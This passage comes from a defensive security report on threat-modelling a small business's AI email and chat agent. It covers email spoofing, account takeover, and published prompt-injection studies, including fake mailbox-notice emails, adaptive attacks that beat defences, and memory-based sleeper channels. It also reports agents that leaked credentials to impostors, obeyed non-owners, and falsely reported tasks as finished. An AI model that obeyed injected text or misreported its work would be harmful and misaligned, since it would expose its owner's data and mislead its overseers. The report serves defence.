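Email has no pairing step, and a sender can type any name and address into the From line. Three checks limit this kind of forgery. The receiving mail server carries them out using records that each domain publishes in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory of names. These are the relevant headers, shortened, of an invented email from Maria to the freelancer:

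```
Return-Path: <bounces@mail.hartleyfoods.example>
Received: from mail.hartleyfoods.example (192.0.2.25)
    by mx.studio.example
Authentication-Results: mx.studio.example;
    spf=pass smtp.mailfrom=mail.hartleyfoods.example;
    dkim=pass header.d=hartleyfoods.example;
    dmarc=pass header.from=hartleyfoods.example
DKIM-Signature: d=hartleyfoods.example; s=k1;
    h=from:to:subject:date; bh=...; b=...
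From: "Maria Hartley" <maria@hartleyfoods.example>
To: orders@studio.example
Subject: Print files
```

1. SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the sending server. The freelancer's mail server takes the domain in the return path, `mail.hartleyfoods.example`, looks up which servers may send for it, and finds 192.0.2.25 among them. SPF ignores the From line, which is the address people normally see.
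2. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the content. Maria's mail server computed a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the body (`bh`) and signed it together with the headers listed under `h`. The freelancer's server fetches the public key that `hartleyfoods.example` publishes under the name `k1` and verifies the signature (`b`). A pass shows that someone with the domain's private key signed this text and that nobody has changed it since.
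3. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these results to the From line. It passes if SPF or DKIM has passed for a domain that matches the one in From. Here both match. The DKIM domain is identical, and the SPF domain is a subdomain, which DMARC accepts by default. One match would have been enough.

The DMARC pass shows that a system authorised by `hartleyfoods.example` sent or signed the message. It doesn't cover the part of the address before the @ sign, so the freelancer relies on Maria's mail provider to stop a colleague from writing as `maria`. It doesn't cover the display name either. The pass is therefore good evidence about the account's domain but weak evidence about the rest of the four claims.

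When a message fails DMARC, what happens to it depends partly on the policy the domain owner has published. The owner can ask receiving servers to refuse the message (`reject`), treat it as suspicious (`quarantine`), or take no action (`none`). If Maria's company publishes `none`, or no DMARC record at all, an email that forges her exact address may still reach the freelancer's inbox. Genuine mail can fail too, because forwarding often breaks SPF and mailing lists that add a footer break DKIM signatures. If the freelancer blocks every message that fails, she will lose some real orders.

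Ordinary code, rather than the model, should read email authentication results, because an attacker can write a false `Authentication-Results` line into an email or state in the body that the message is verified. The code should accept only the line that the owner's mail server added, compare the sender's full address with a stored one, and decide which tools the agent may use for that message.

### Mail that passes and still misleads

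An attacker who can't forge Maria's domain has several other options. In each of the cases below, DMARC can pass.

| What the attacker does | Domain that passes DMARC | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Writes from a free webmail account under Maria's name | The webmail provider's | Account |
| Registers a domain that looks like Maria's | The lookalike | Account |
| Resends a message that a domain has signed | The original signer's | Authorship, or the intended recipient and time |
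| Gets a company's help desk or web form to send the text | The company's or its supplier's | Authorship |
| Logs in to Maria's mailbox | Maria's | Authorship |

Software can catch the webmail account and the lookalike domain by comparing the full address with the one on Maria's earlier invoices. A comparison in code detects even one changed letter, which a model may overlook.

Replay works because a DKIM signature doesn't cover the delivery address that mail servers use, which can differ from the To line. Someone who receives a signed message can send it on to thousands of others, and the signature stays valid as long as the body and signed headers don't change. Domains can optionally put an expiry time in their signatures. In April 2025 the software developer Nick Johnson publicised a phishing email that used this method. The attackers had got Google to send them a genuine security alert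 containing text they chose, then passed it on with Google's signature intact.

An attacker can also get a company's own systems to send the message. In January 2026, users reported a surge of spam sent through the Zendesk customer-support accounts of real companies such as Live Nation and Tinder, though the companies hadn't written it. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, these emails often got past spam filters, and Zendesk denied a breach and attributed them to relay spam.

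A hijacked mailbox is the hardest case, because the attacker writes from the right address and can read the earlier conversation. *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026), from the security company Barracuda, describes a staged attack of this kind. The testers started with one employee's account and used Microsoft's Copilot to find out who ran the company and to draft a phishing email in the employee's style, as part of an existing conversation. The chief executive clicked the link in the email, which gave the testers access to his mailbox.

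Chadha's *Your email knows where your money is* describes how testers asked Copilot to summarise recent financial emails and found a pending transfer of $247,500. The testers wrote to the finance team from the chief executive's real account, asking them to use new bank details, and the team sent the money to the testers. A forwarding rule diverted the finance team's replies, so any emailed question would have gone to the testers. According to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*, security systems missed the activity because every email came from a legitimate, properly authenticated account.

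This was a controlled test by a company that sells email security, so it shows that the steps can work but not how often criminals complete them. Login codes don't always prevent the attack. In another Barracuda test, described in *The Red Team Report* (2026), the attackers captured a logged-in session within two minutes of the victim's click, even though the victim had completed the extra login step. Barracuda also says that attackers use one in seven hijacked accounts to launch further attacks, a figure Help Net Security reported from a product announcement. Even if the true share is several times lower, a business with hundreds of correspondents should expect an email from a hijacked account at some point.

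On 7 October 2026 Barracuda described a phishing email with the same address in its From and To lines. It came from a public-sector domain and had a spam score that marked it as trusted, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The email carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions that could make an AI assistant's summary present the message as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was.

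The matching addresses could mean that the attacker forged the From line, or that the attacker had hijacked the mailbox, addressed the email to it and put the real targets in blind copy. The freelancer might want her agent to treat mail from her own address as instructions from her, so that she can email it tasks while travelling. But that rule would give her authority to anyone who could forge her address or log in to her mailbox.

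### Chat accounts that change hands

WhatsApp, Signal and Telegram carry messages only from devices that have logged in to an account, so forging a sender is harder than with email. Attackers mostly try to take over a real account instead, and the gateway then accepts their messages because the account identifier is correct.

An attacker can take over a messaging account by SIM swapping. The attacker persuades or bribes a mobile carrier to move the victim's number to the attacker's SIM card, receives the login codes sent by text message, and registers the account on another phone. In May 2025 a US court sentenced Eric Council Jr. to 14 months in prison for his part in a SIM swapping attack. He had used a fake identity card to get a replacement SIM for a number linked to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's X account. His accomplices then posted a false announcement about Bitcoin from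 that account.

SIM swapping takes separate effort for each victim, and victims tend to notice because their phone loses service. The FBI's complaint centre received 982 reports of it in 2024, compared with more than 193,000 of phishing and spoofing. Many victims never report either crime, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a small business is far more likely to encounter phishing. Requiring a PIN to re-register a number with the messaging service also blocks most of these takeovers.

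Fraudulent device linking takes less effort. WhatsApp and Signal let users link a computer to their account by scanning a QR code or entering a short code on their phone. An attacker can trick the victim into linking the attacker's device instead. The victim's phone keeps working, so the attacker may read and send messages for weeks before anyone checks the list of linked devices. Someone who holds the victim's unlocked phone for a minute can link a device without tricking the victim.

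Google's threat researchers reported in February 2025 that groups aligned with Russia were using malicious QR codes to link their own devices to victims' Signal accounts. In December 2025 the security company Gen Digital described a WhatsApp campaign that it called GhostPairing. Victims received a link from someone they knew, supposedly to a photo. They entered their phone number on a fake page, then typed the code it showed them into WhatsApp. The attackers could then message the victim's contacts from the hijacked account, which helped them hijack more accounts.

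In February 2026 two German security agencies, the BfV and the BSI, warned of phishing on Signal against politicians, military staff, diplomats and journalists. Some attackers posed as Signal support and asked for the PIN or verification code, which let them take over the whole account. Others used a QR code to link a device. A brochure designer is a far less valuable target, but the GhostPairing campaign spread through the contacts of ordinary people like the freelancer's WhatsApp customers.

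A threat model for the freelancer's agent should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes write from a customer's real WhatsApp account. If the attacker controls the freelancer's own account, the agent may treat the attacker as its owner. Signing each owner command with a key on her device could reduce that risk, provided the attacker doesn't also control the device.

### How agents respond to impostors

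An agent may not use the information it has, even when that information is enough to spot an impostor. In *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis tested this with an OpenClaw agent called Pinchy, which monitored a Gmail inbox filled with invented business data. Varonis ran four phishing scenarios under two sets of instructions, one generic and one strict. The strict set told the agent to verify identities before acting on sensitive requests. The underlying models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

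In the first scenario, "Dan", supposedly the team lead, wrote from an outside Gmail account instead of his company address and asked for access to a test environment during an emergency. Pinchy searched the mailbox and sent him cloud access keys, database connection details and login credentials for a server. In the second, the sender casually asked for the week's customer export, and Pinchy sent a file on 247 business customers. Pinchy failed both scenarios under both sets of instructions. Its reasoning trace after the first contained the rule, but Pinchy had put the emergency ahead of checking who was asking.

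The agent did better against technical tricks. Under the generic instructions, it opened the page from a fake gift-card offer and entered made-up login details, but under the strict instructions it blocked the page at once. Under both sets of instructions, it investigated a malicious request for access to a Google account and stopped before granting access.

Varonis distinguishes this kind of agent phishing from prompt injection, because a plausible request needs no hidden text and no attempt to override the agent's instructions. A filter for injected instructions could therefore miss Dan's email. SPF, DKIM and DMARC wouldn't have stopped it either, since mail sent from a real Gmail account normally passes all three for `gmail.com`. A few lines of code comparing the sender's address with the staff directory would have caught it.

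The post describes individual outcomes without giving the number of runs, so a success rate can't be calculated from it. It is still good evidence that a written instruction to verify the sender can fail, because the failure occurred under the profile designed to prevent it. Varonis recommends limiting the data an agent can reach based on who triggered the task, and requiring human approval before the agent forwards credentials or writes to someone for the first time. Either measure would have limited the damage in the first scenario, even if the agent had still accepted Dan's message as genuine.

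*Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Shapira and colleagues, tested more kinds of failure in a less controlled setting. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers, with agents that had email accounts, Discord access, persistent memory and a command line. *ClawSafety* (2026), a later benchmark of agent safety, describes them as OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines, with real Discord and ProtonMail accounts. The eleven published case studies include agents obeying people who weren't their owners, revealing sensitive information and falling for spoofed identities. In several cases, agents also reported that they had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so an owner can't rely on an agent's report that it has dealt with an impostor.

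*ClawSafety* concludes that agents can't reliably distinguish the owner's instructions from anyone else's, and that this is a structural weakness that a bug fix won't remove. Eleven cases chosen to illustrate failures can't establish this on their own, and Shapira and colleagues also report some attempts that failed. But the conclusion fits the evidence on role confusion described earlier, since a model that can confuse system text with user text can't reliably identify which user wrote a passage.

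### Shared agents: one set of permissions for everyone

Even if every sender is who they claim to be, the agent still has to decide what each may ask for. OpenClaw does little to separate senders' permissions, because all admitted senders share the agent's authority to use its tools. If the agent can read the freelancer's folders, any admitted customer can try to get it to read them.

Separate sessions keep one customer's conversation out of another's, but they don't give each customer separate permissions. Whether the freelancer has separate sessions may also depend on when she installed the software. According to a May 2026 copy of the documentation, OpenClaw's command-line set-up turned them on by default, but according to the current page, set-up leaves the setting unchanged.

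Slash commands are the main exception, because the owner can restrict them to certain senders. That restriction covers only the typed command, so a customer who can't run it may still ask the model in plain words for something similar. The tool policy then determines whether the agent can comply.

OpenClaw widened its stated trust boundary during 2026. The May copy assumed a personal assistant with one trusted user per gateway. By July, OpenClaw described the boundary as a single operator or a team whose members trust each other, and listed group chats and use by several people as supported within it. It also changed its advice on open group access, which the May copy called a last resort and the current page treats as normal for a private room of trusted colleagues, friends or family.

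The May copy already accepted an agent shared by a company team, as long as everyone was within the same trust boundary and the agent was used only for business, so the change was smaller than it looks. The wider wording also didn't add isolation between users. OpenClaw now has named roles for team members who operate the gateway, but it describes them as guardrails for collaboration and still tells owners to run separate gateways for people who might act against one another.

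A team gives an attacker more accounts to hijack. Suppose, for illustration, that each member's account had a 2% chance of takeover in a year, independently of the others. An agent that takes instructions from one person would then face a 2% risk, and one that takes instructions from ten would face about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Real takeovers aren't independent, since an attacker who hijacks one account can more easily fool that person's colleagues. Trust between colleagues doesn't reduce this risk and may increase it, because they have less reason to question each other's requests.

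Like the client's staff in Slack, the freelancer's customers don't fit even the wider boundary, because the customers don't know one another and some of them compete. Under OpenClaw's own rule, she needs at least two gateways, preferably under separate user accounts or on separate machines. Her own gateway would have access to her files and the command line, while the customers' gateway would be able to do little more than take orders. The customers' gateway still shouldn't hold anything that one customer mustn't see, because all of them share its permissions.

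### Which identity failures to assume

The table applies the three questions from the start of the report to each channel. Failures in the middle column are easy enough to cause, or common enough, that a threat model should always include them. The security claim need not cover failures in the last column if the stated condition holds.

| Channel | Assume that an attacker can | Exclude only under a condition |
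|---|---|---|
| Email | Use a known name with another address, register a lookalike domain, replay signed mail, or write from a correspondent's hijacked mailbox | Forging an exact domain, if that domain publishes `reject` and the owner's mail server enforces it |
| WhatsApp and Signal | Write from an admitted person's account after a takeover or device linking | SIM swapping, if accounts have a registration PIN and neither owner nor senders are valuable targets |
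| Telegram | Write from an admitted person's hijacked account | Recycled usernames, if the allowlist contains only numeric identifiers |
| Discord, Slack and Matrix | Copy any display name, or write from a hijacked account | Admission by display name, if the software is up to date and name matching is off |
| Group or shared agent | Use any member's account to request anything the tools allow | A hostile member, if the group is one team whose members trust each other |
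| Webhook | Put text in any field that the sending service passes on | A forged service, if the gateway verifies every request |

The freelancer can meet most of the conditions in an afternoon by updating the software, replacing names with identifiers and checking her domain's records. The PIN condition is harder to meet because she can set a PIN on her own account but can only ask her customers to set one on theirs.

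No gateway setting prevents an attacker from using a customer's hijacked account, so the freelancer has to limit what the agent will do in response to an accepted message. The agent can safely tell Maria's account when her brochure will be ready, since a thief would gain little from the answer. But it should wait for the freelancer to confirm the request through another channel before it sends print files to a new address, changes bank details or releases a password. If the request came by WhatsApp, the freelancer can call Maria on a number she already had, because a reply on WhatsApp would go to whoever controls the account.

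## The remote attacker: knowledge, attempts and success rates

An attacker can reach the freelancer's agent with less effort than it takes to hijack a customer's account. The weakest attacker worth modelling knows one address and can send messages to it. *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, the study of email agents mentioned earlier, assumes this attacker, who controls only the content of an email. They have no access to the victim's device, password, mail server or agent software, and they can't change the system prompt or choose what the victim asks the agent. If the attack succeeds, the attacker can do only what the victim has allowed the agent to do, such as searching, sending or deleting mail.

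### What else the attacker may have

Five further capabilities make this attacker stronger.

| Capability | What the attacker gains | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Attacks that fit the agent's tools, model and prompts | Reading the documentation, or the source code if it is public |
| Feedback | A way to tell a near miss from a complete failure | A reply, a leaked file or a request to the attacker's server |
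| Repeated attempts | More chances to succeed | More messages, from new addresses if necessary |
| A practice copy | Thousands of trials that the victim never sees | The same software, access to the same model and a test mailbox |
| A model that writes attacks | New variants with little human work | An ordinary language model |

If the software is open source, an attacker who knows which product the target uses can set up a copy to practice on. Anyone can install the same version of OpenClaw as the freelancer, connect their own mailbox and pay for the same model. But they can't copy her saved notes, her instructions to the agent or her mail.

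In *From Assistant to Double Agent*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for their OpenClaw security benchmark. Their attacker may know the public interface, the tool descriptions and the general properties of the model family, but not the user's private data or what is in the agent's memory. The attacker also sees the agent's outputs and tool calls and can adapt to them. A stranger who emails the freelancer would see far less of her agent, but could watch the outputs and tool calls of a practice copy.

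Some self-hosted models treat certain character strings in ordinary text as role tags, so an attacker who knows the model family can try to forge a system message. OpenClaw removes the most common of these strings from outside content before passing it to the model.

Writing the attacks also takes little effort. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* used DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download and run without a provider's limits. The paper found that commercial models sometimes refused direct requests for attack text but produced usable text when the task was framed differently. A threat model should assume that the attacker can produce well-written text.

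The owner has some influence over two of the attacker's five capabilities, feedback and the number of attempts. The other three are outside her control, and an attacker needs few resources to get them, so she should assume an attacker has them even if her business is small.

### One email about a false mailbox problem

Most published injections order the model to drop its task and do something else. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, four templates of this kind achieved the attacker's stated goal in 4.58% to 8.13% of attempts. Such orders conflict with the system prompt and the owner's request, and developers train models to refuse actions such as forwarding private mail to a stranger.

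The researchers' own attack is an email that gives the agent false information about the mailbox. It imitates a technical notice, for instance that storage is full or a delivery has failed, and presents the attacker's action as a repair the agent must make before it can finish the owner's task. An agent asked to read the latest email may forward a bill to the attacker and then go back to reading the email.

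The trials of this attack covered six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each running in four agent frameworks. Each email had one of four goals: stealing private mail, sending phishing messages to a contact, showing the owner false content, or cluttering or deleting mail. The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 trials, or 73.54%. Its success rate was lowest against Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 57.5%, and highest against DeepSeek-V3.2, at 85%. The trials reused the same 120 emails across the four frameworks, so they provide less evidence than 480 independent trials would.

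Good writing accounts for only part of the gain. When the researchers gave a language model just the goal and let it write freely, its attacks succeeded 14.38% of the time, or 22.50% when they told it to write as a mail administrator. TAP, the best of three automated methods for refining attacks, reached 33.13%. Removing the false mailbox state from the researchers' own attack cut its success rate to 23.13%, while removing the argument that linked the state to the requested action cut it to 40.42%, so the false state contributed more than the argument.

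Spam filters may not help much. Four popular open classifiers for spam and phishing each flagged between 5% and 9.2% of the 120 emails. These classifiers look for signs such as suspicious links and requests for passwords, which an email written for an agent doesn't need.

The researchers then attacked 63 real email-agent applications, using their own mailboxes filled with invented data. An attack succeeded if the agent sent a planted billing email to the researchers' account. They varied the model in one set of tests and the mail provider in another, for 870 combinations. The two sets appear to share the 63 runs that used Gmail with GPT-5.2. The attack eventually succeeded against every combination, after an average of 1.84 attempts in the first set and 1.89 in the second. The average for each model ranged from 1.41 attempts for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 2.40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

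If every attempt had the same chance of success, an average of 1.84 attempts implies that a single email worked about 54% of the time. In the controlled trials, emails with the same goal succeeded 77% of the time, so the real applications were harder to attack. This difference gave their users little protection, because the attacker could send another email.

In 57 of the 63 applications, the agent could act on the mailbox without asking the user to confirm each action. The researchers reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged it. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, the standard labels for publicly recorded vulnerabilities. The researchers withheld the identifiers because the flaws were still unfixed when the paper came out.

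They also tested defences against the same attack. Warnings, markers around the email, repetition of the owner's request and detectors based on language models left the success rate between 69.6% and 72.9%. A system prompt written to make the agent distrust unverified claims about the mailbox lowered it to 60.6%. Defences that examined the agent's actions reduced it further. AlignmentCheck, which reviews the agent's reasoning and proposed action for signs of manipulation, lowered the rate to 37.5%. Progent, which limits tool calls to those the user's task requires, lowered it to 26.7%.

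The researchers' own defence, EmailStateGuard, stopped all 480 attempts. It checks directly with the mail provider whether the claimed problem exists, then checks whether the user's task allows the proposed action and recipient. The first check detects the false claim this attack depends on, but it would do less against an email that makes no claim about the mailbox, such as a plausible request from a supposed colleague. The paper reports no attempt to redesign the attack to get past the guard.

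### Attacks designed to beat a particular defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 other published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Adaptive attacks, which are changed in response to the defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

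In all of the attacks, the attacker repeatedly proposes a text, scores the result and revises the most promising versions. In the automated search, a language model wrote eight candidates at a time and another model scored how close each one came to succeeding. The first model then received selected past attempts, with their scores, and tried to improve on them.

Two of the defences change only the text the model reads. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed set to 96% with the search. Three of four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through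 71%. The rates for the search are the share of test scenarios in which it eventually found a working text, not the chance that a single email will succeed.

Keeping a defence secret adds little protection, as attacks on a defence called MELON show. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, the call probably came from injected text, and MELON flags it. A search for attacks got past MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time with full knowledge. OpenClaw publishes its code, so its users should plan for an attacker who knows the defence.

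Human attackers did even better. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset where the search could be compared with the humans, it succeeded in 69% of cases, while the humans collectively succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger writing to the freelancer lacks. The human competitors watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search received the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all. A practice copy supplies much of the same feedback, but it has to resemble the target. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* used TAP and the other two automated methods to develop emails against older open models, then sent the finished emails to agents running newer ones. The emails succeeded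 between 5% and 33% of the time. The attacks and targets differed in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive, but an attacker who practises on the wrong model probably loses much of the benefit.

All 12 defences train the model or change or inspect what it reads and writes, so the results don't show that an attacker could get past a control that removes a tool from the agent. Nasr and colleagues still see value in detectors, which block unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. They also point out that no test of this kind can prove a defence robust, since failing to break it doesn't rule out that another attack would succeed.

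### How repeated attempts add up

Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with chance 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all *n* attempts fail with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 1% and the attacker makes *n* = 100 independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% success rate is realistic for a well-defended system. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that rate in tests where an adaptive attacker combined several known techniques, and calls it a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

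If a better model lowers *p* to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but 1,000 attempts bring it back to 63%. The attacker therefore has to send about ten times as many messages for the same chance of success, which matters a lot if each message takes work but very little if a program sends them.

An attacker can also spread the attempts across many people, and can succeed even when the risk to each owner looks low. In the earlier estimate, 100,000 emails reached a hundred agents. If each agent had a 1% chance of obeying, the attacker would have the same 63% chance of at least one victim, while the freelancer's own risk from that campaign would be 1%.

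The formula also helps interpret a result of zero. None of the 480 attacks on EmailStateGuard succeeded, but the researchers' 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends up to 0.79%. At that rate, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. The guard wouldn't necessarily fail that often, because a check against the provider's records either covers a given lie or doesn't, but 480 trials can't rule it out.

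Real attempts are rarely independent, and the formula can err in either direction.

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, for the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds, gives too high an answer when targets differ. Suppose half of all agents obey 2% of attempts and the other half never obey. The average success rate is 1%, from which the formula gives a 63% chance of success after 100 attempts, but the actual chance against an agent picked at random is only about 43%. Measurements of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, and 99% for 100, which is far too high, presumably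 because some of the test cases were much harder than others.

Attempts are also not independent when the attacker sends the same text to many agents that run the same model. If the text works on one, it will probably work on many. The attacker is then less likely to get any victims than with independent attempts, but gets more of them when the text works.

The formula gives too low an answer when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. One of the attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* started with simple proposals that the model refused at once, then found a few texts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. An estimate of *p* based on its early failures would have been far too low.

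The owner can learn too. If she notices the fifth strange email and disconnects the mailbox, the other 95 attempts never happen.

### What the 2026 system cards report

The figures below come from two system cards, documents in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. Anthropic published both in 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Opus 5 in July. VentureBeat reported the first card's figures, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the second's. Safeguards here are protections that the developer adds around the model.

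| Model | Test | Safeguards | First attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | None | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | None | 17.8% | 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | On | – | 57.1% by the 200th |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection benchmark | Not specified | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
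| Claude Opus 4.8 | Same benchmark | Not specified | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same benchmark | Not specified | – | 2.6% within 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Same benchmark | Not specified | – | 5.9% within 15 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Same benchmark | Not specified | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Same benchmark | Not specified | – | 20.0% within 15 |

According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising another outlet's report, Anthropic developed the July benchmark with Gray Swan and with British and American government institutes for AI safety and standards. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces, and uses 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. The outside partners make the comparison more credible, but Anthropic published it and was comparing its own model with its competitors'.

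The July results are a real improvement. Within 15 attempts, an attacker was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Claude Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked in 129 test scenarios with browser agents. A tenfold reduction is useful to an owner who mainly worries about mass email, because an attacker who sends everyone the same text will mostly succeed against people with weaker models.

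OpenClaw's maintainers tell owners to use the strongest recent model for any agent that has tools, and to keep older and smaller models away from untrusted inboxes. The evidence supports part of this advice. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) collected 194,331 attacks through an online game and used them to build a benchmark for 34 models. Models with more reasoning ability resisted the attacks better, but size made no consistent difference. A freelancer choosing a model should therefore look for published injection results rather than assume the largest model is the safest.

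A low attack success rate in one setting doesn't guarantee protection in another. Attackers never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in one setting, but succeeded more than three-quarters of the time in another. Safeguards lowered the second rate, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more than half the time. Neither setting closely matches that of the freelancer, whose agent reads mail, opens web pages and runs commands.

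Results can also change when the test changes. VentureBeat reports that the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at 0% when it operated a computer with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before acting. The rate for the next model, Opus 4.6, began at 17.8% in what looks like a similar test. Either the newer model was more vulnerable or it faced stronger attacks, and the percentages alone aren't enough to tell which. VentureBeat also says that Opus 4.5's rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% came from coding environments, while The Decoder attributes them to Gray Swan's benchmark, so published accounts of the same test can disagree about what it covered.

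Fifteen attempts is also few for an attacker with a practice copy. And if the 1,130 attacks came from a prepared collection, as TechFeed's description suggests, the benchmark measures resistance to attacks that already existed. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, defences with attack success rates of 1% or 2% on such collections were beaten by attacks written specifically for them. That study didn't include Claude Opus 5, so it doesn't show that an adaptive attacker would beat that model 95% of the time. The success rate for such an attacker is unknown, but it is probably higher than 2%.

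OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic's results are consistent with this, since attack success rates can keep falling without reaching zero.

### What it means to assume that the model can be manipulated

OpenClaw advises assuming that the model can be manipulated, and warns that system prompt instructions are "soft guidance only". Enforcement has to come from tool policies, approvals, sandboxes and allowlists.

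The designer should assume that the attacker chooses the model's tool calls, and work out what could happen. If a run has access to the command line, a hostile email that succeeds lets the attacker run commands on the freelancer's computer, whether it had a 20% or a 0.2% chance of working. If the run can only read mail and write a summary for her, the attacker can mislead her but can't take her files, as long as no program that displays the summary sends data out. The security claim therefore depends mostly on limits on what each run may do.

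The choice of model still matters under this assumption, because attack success rates help an owner estimate how often she will have to deal with an incident. If she received 50 hostile emails a year and each had a 0.2% chance of working, she would face about a 10% chance of at least one success. She might accept that risk for a misleading summary, which she can correct, but not for the loss of every customer's files. With a 5% chance per email, the yearly figure would be about 92%, and even misleading summaries would become a regular nuisance. Both figures are rough because they treat the emails as independent.

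Limiting an attacker's feedback and attempts is worthwhile for the same reason. The agent shouldn't answer strangers automatically, and the app that displays its output shouldn't load images from URLs in the text, which was how data left Copilot in the EchoLeak attack. A limit on messages per sender slows down an approved WhatsApp contact but does little against email, where an attacker can easily create new addresses. Alerting the owner to blocked tool calls is more useful for email. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance, so an owner alerted to the first few blocked calls has time to react. An attacker who has practised privately may need only one or two attempts, so alerts can't be the main defence.

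Asking the owner to approve risky actions also helps. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, the agent stopped 12 of the 127 failed attacks by asking for confirmation or further authorisation. But requiring approval doesn't stop false content from reaching the owner, and she may approve a request that the attacker has made to look routine.

Anyone who has such an agent tested should tell the testers how its defences work, give them a copy to practise on and set the number of attempts. The results should be reported with all three conditions, because an owner learns much more from "No successful attack in 500 attempts by testers who knew the design" than from "99% secure".

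Limits on what a run can do also work against people who simply ask the agent for something they shouldn't have. OpenClaw's maintainers say most failures happen this way.

The freelancer can now state her earlier security claim more precisely. It must hold even if an attacker who writes to her knows how her agent works, has practised on an identical installation, sends as many messages as they like, and gets the model to follow their instructions. It must also hold in later runs, because an injected instruction that the agent saves in its notes can remain there after the run that processed the email.

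## Delayed effects and spread: memory, schedules and other agents

Most tests of prompt injection send the agent a hostile message and check whether it responds as the attacker wanted. For an agent that runs all day, that check comes too early. The freelancer's agent keeps notes between conversations, runs scheduled jobs and looks through the mailbox while she sleeps. If it responds to a hostile email on Monday with a harmless summary, the tester records a failed attack, even if the agent also saved a sentence in its notes that will change what it does three weeks later.

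### How a message takes effect after its session ends

Suppose a stranger emails the freelancer and claims that Hartley Foods, Maria's company, now wants its proofs sent to a different address.

1. The text arrives. The agent reads it while summarising the morning's mail.
2. The agent stores something. It adds a line to its notes on customers, giving the new address for Hartley Foods.
3. The session ends. The email drops out of the model's input, and the note doesn't record who supplied the address.
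4. A later event brings the note back. The freelancer asks the agent to send Maria her proofs, and the agent takes the address from its notes.

In the last step, the freelancer starts the run herself with a genuine request, so the gateway has no basis for rejecting it. The stranger hasn't contacted the agent since the first email. The model may also be less likely to treat the note as suspect than the email, because OpenClaw marks incoming email as untrusted, while the note looks like the agent's own record.

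Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates*, call this pattern a sleeper channel. They classify such attacks by where the agent keeps the text and how far from its entry point the text takes effect. The agent may keep it in long-term memory, a skill it writes for itself, an ordinary file, or a scheduled job. The text may take effect in the same chat on a later day, in a different channel, in a message to one of the owner's contacts, or outside the agent. In one of their scenarios, the agent follows a web guide and adds a line to a start-up file. The computer runs that line the next time the owner opens a terminal, even if the owner has switched off the agent.

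Datamation's *OpenAI Atlas Browser Security Flaw Lets Hackers Attack* (2025) reports that the security company LayerX found flaws in OpenAI's Atlas browser that let attackers plant lasting instructions in ChatGPT's memory.

### An attacker who is admitted but not trusted

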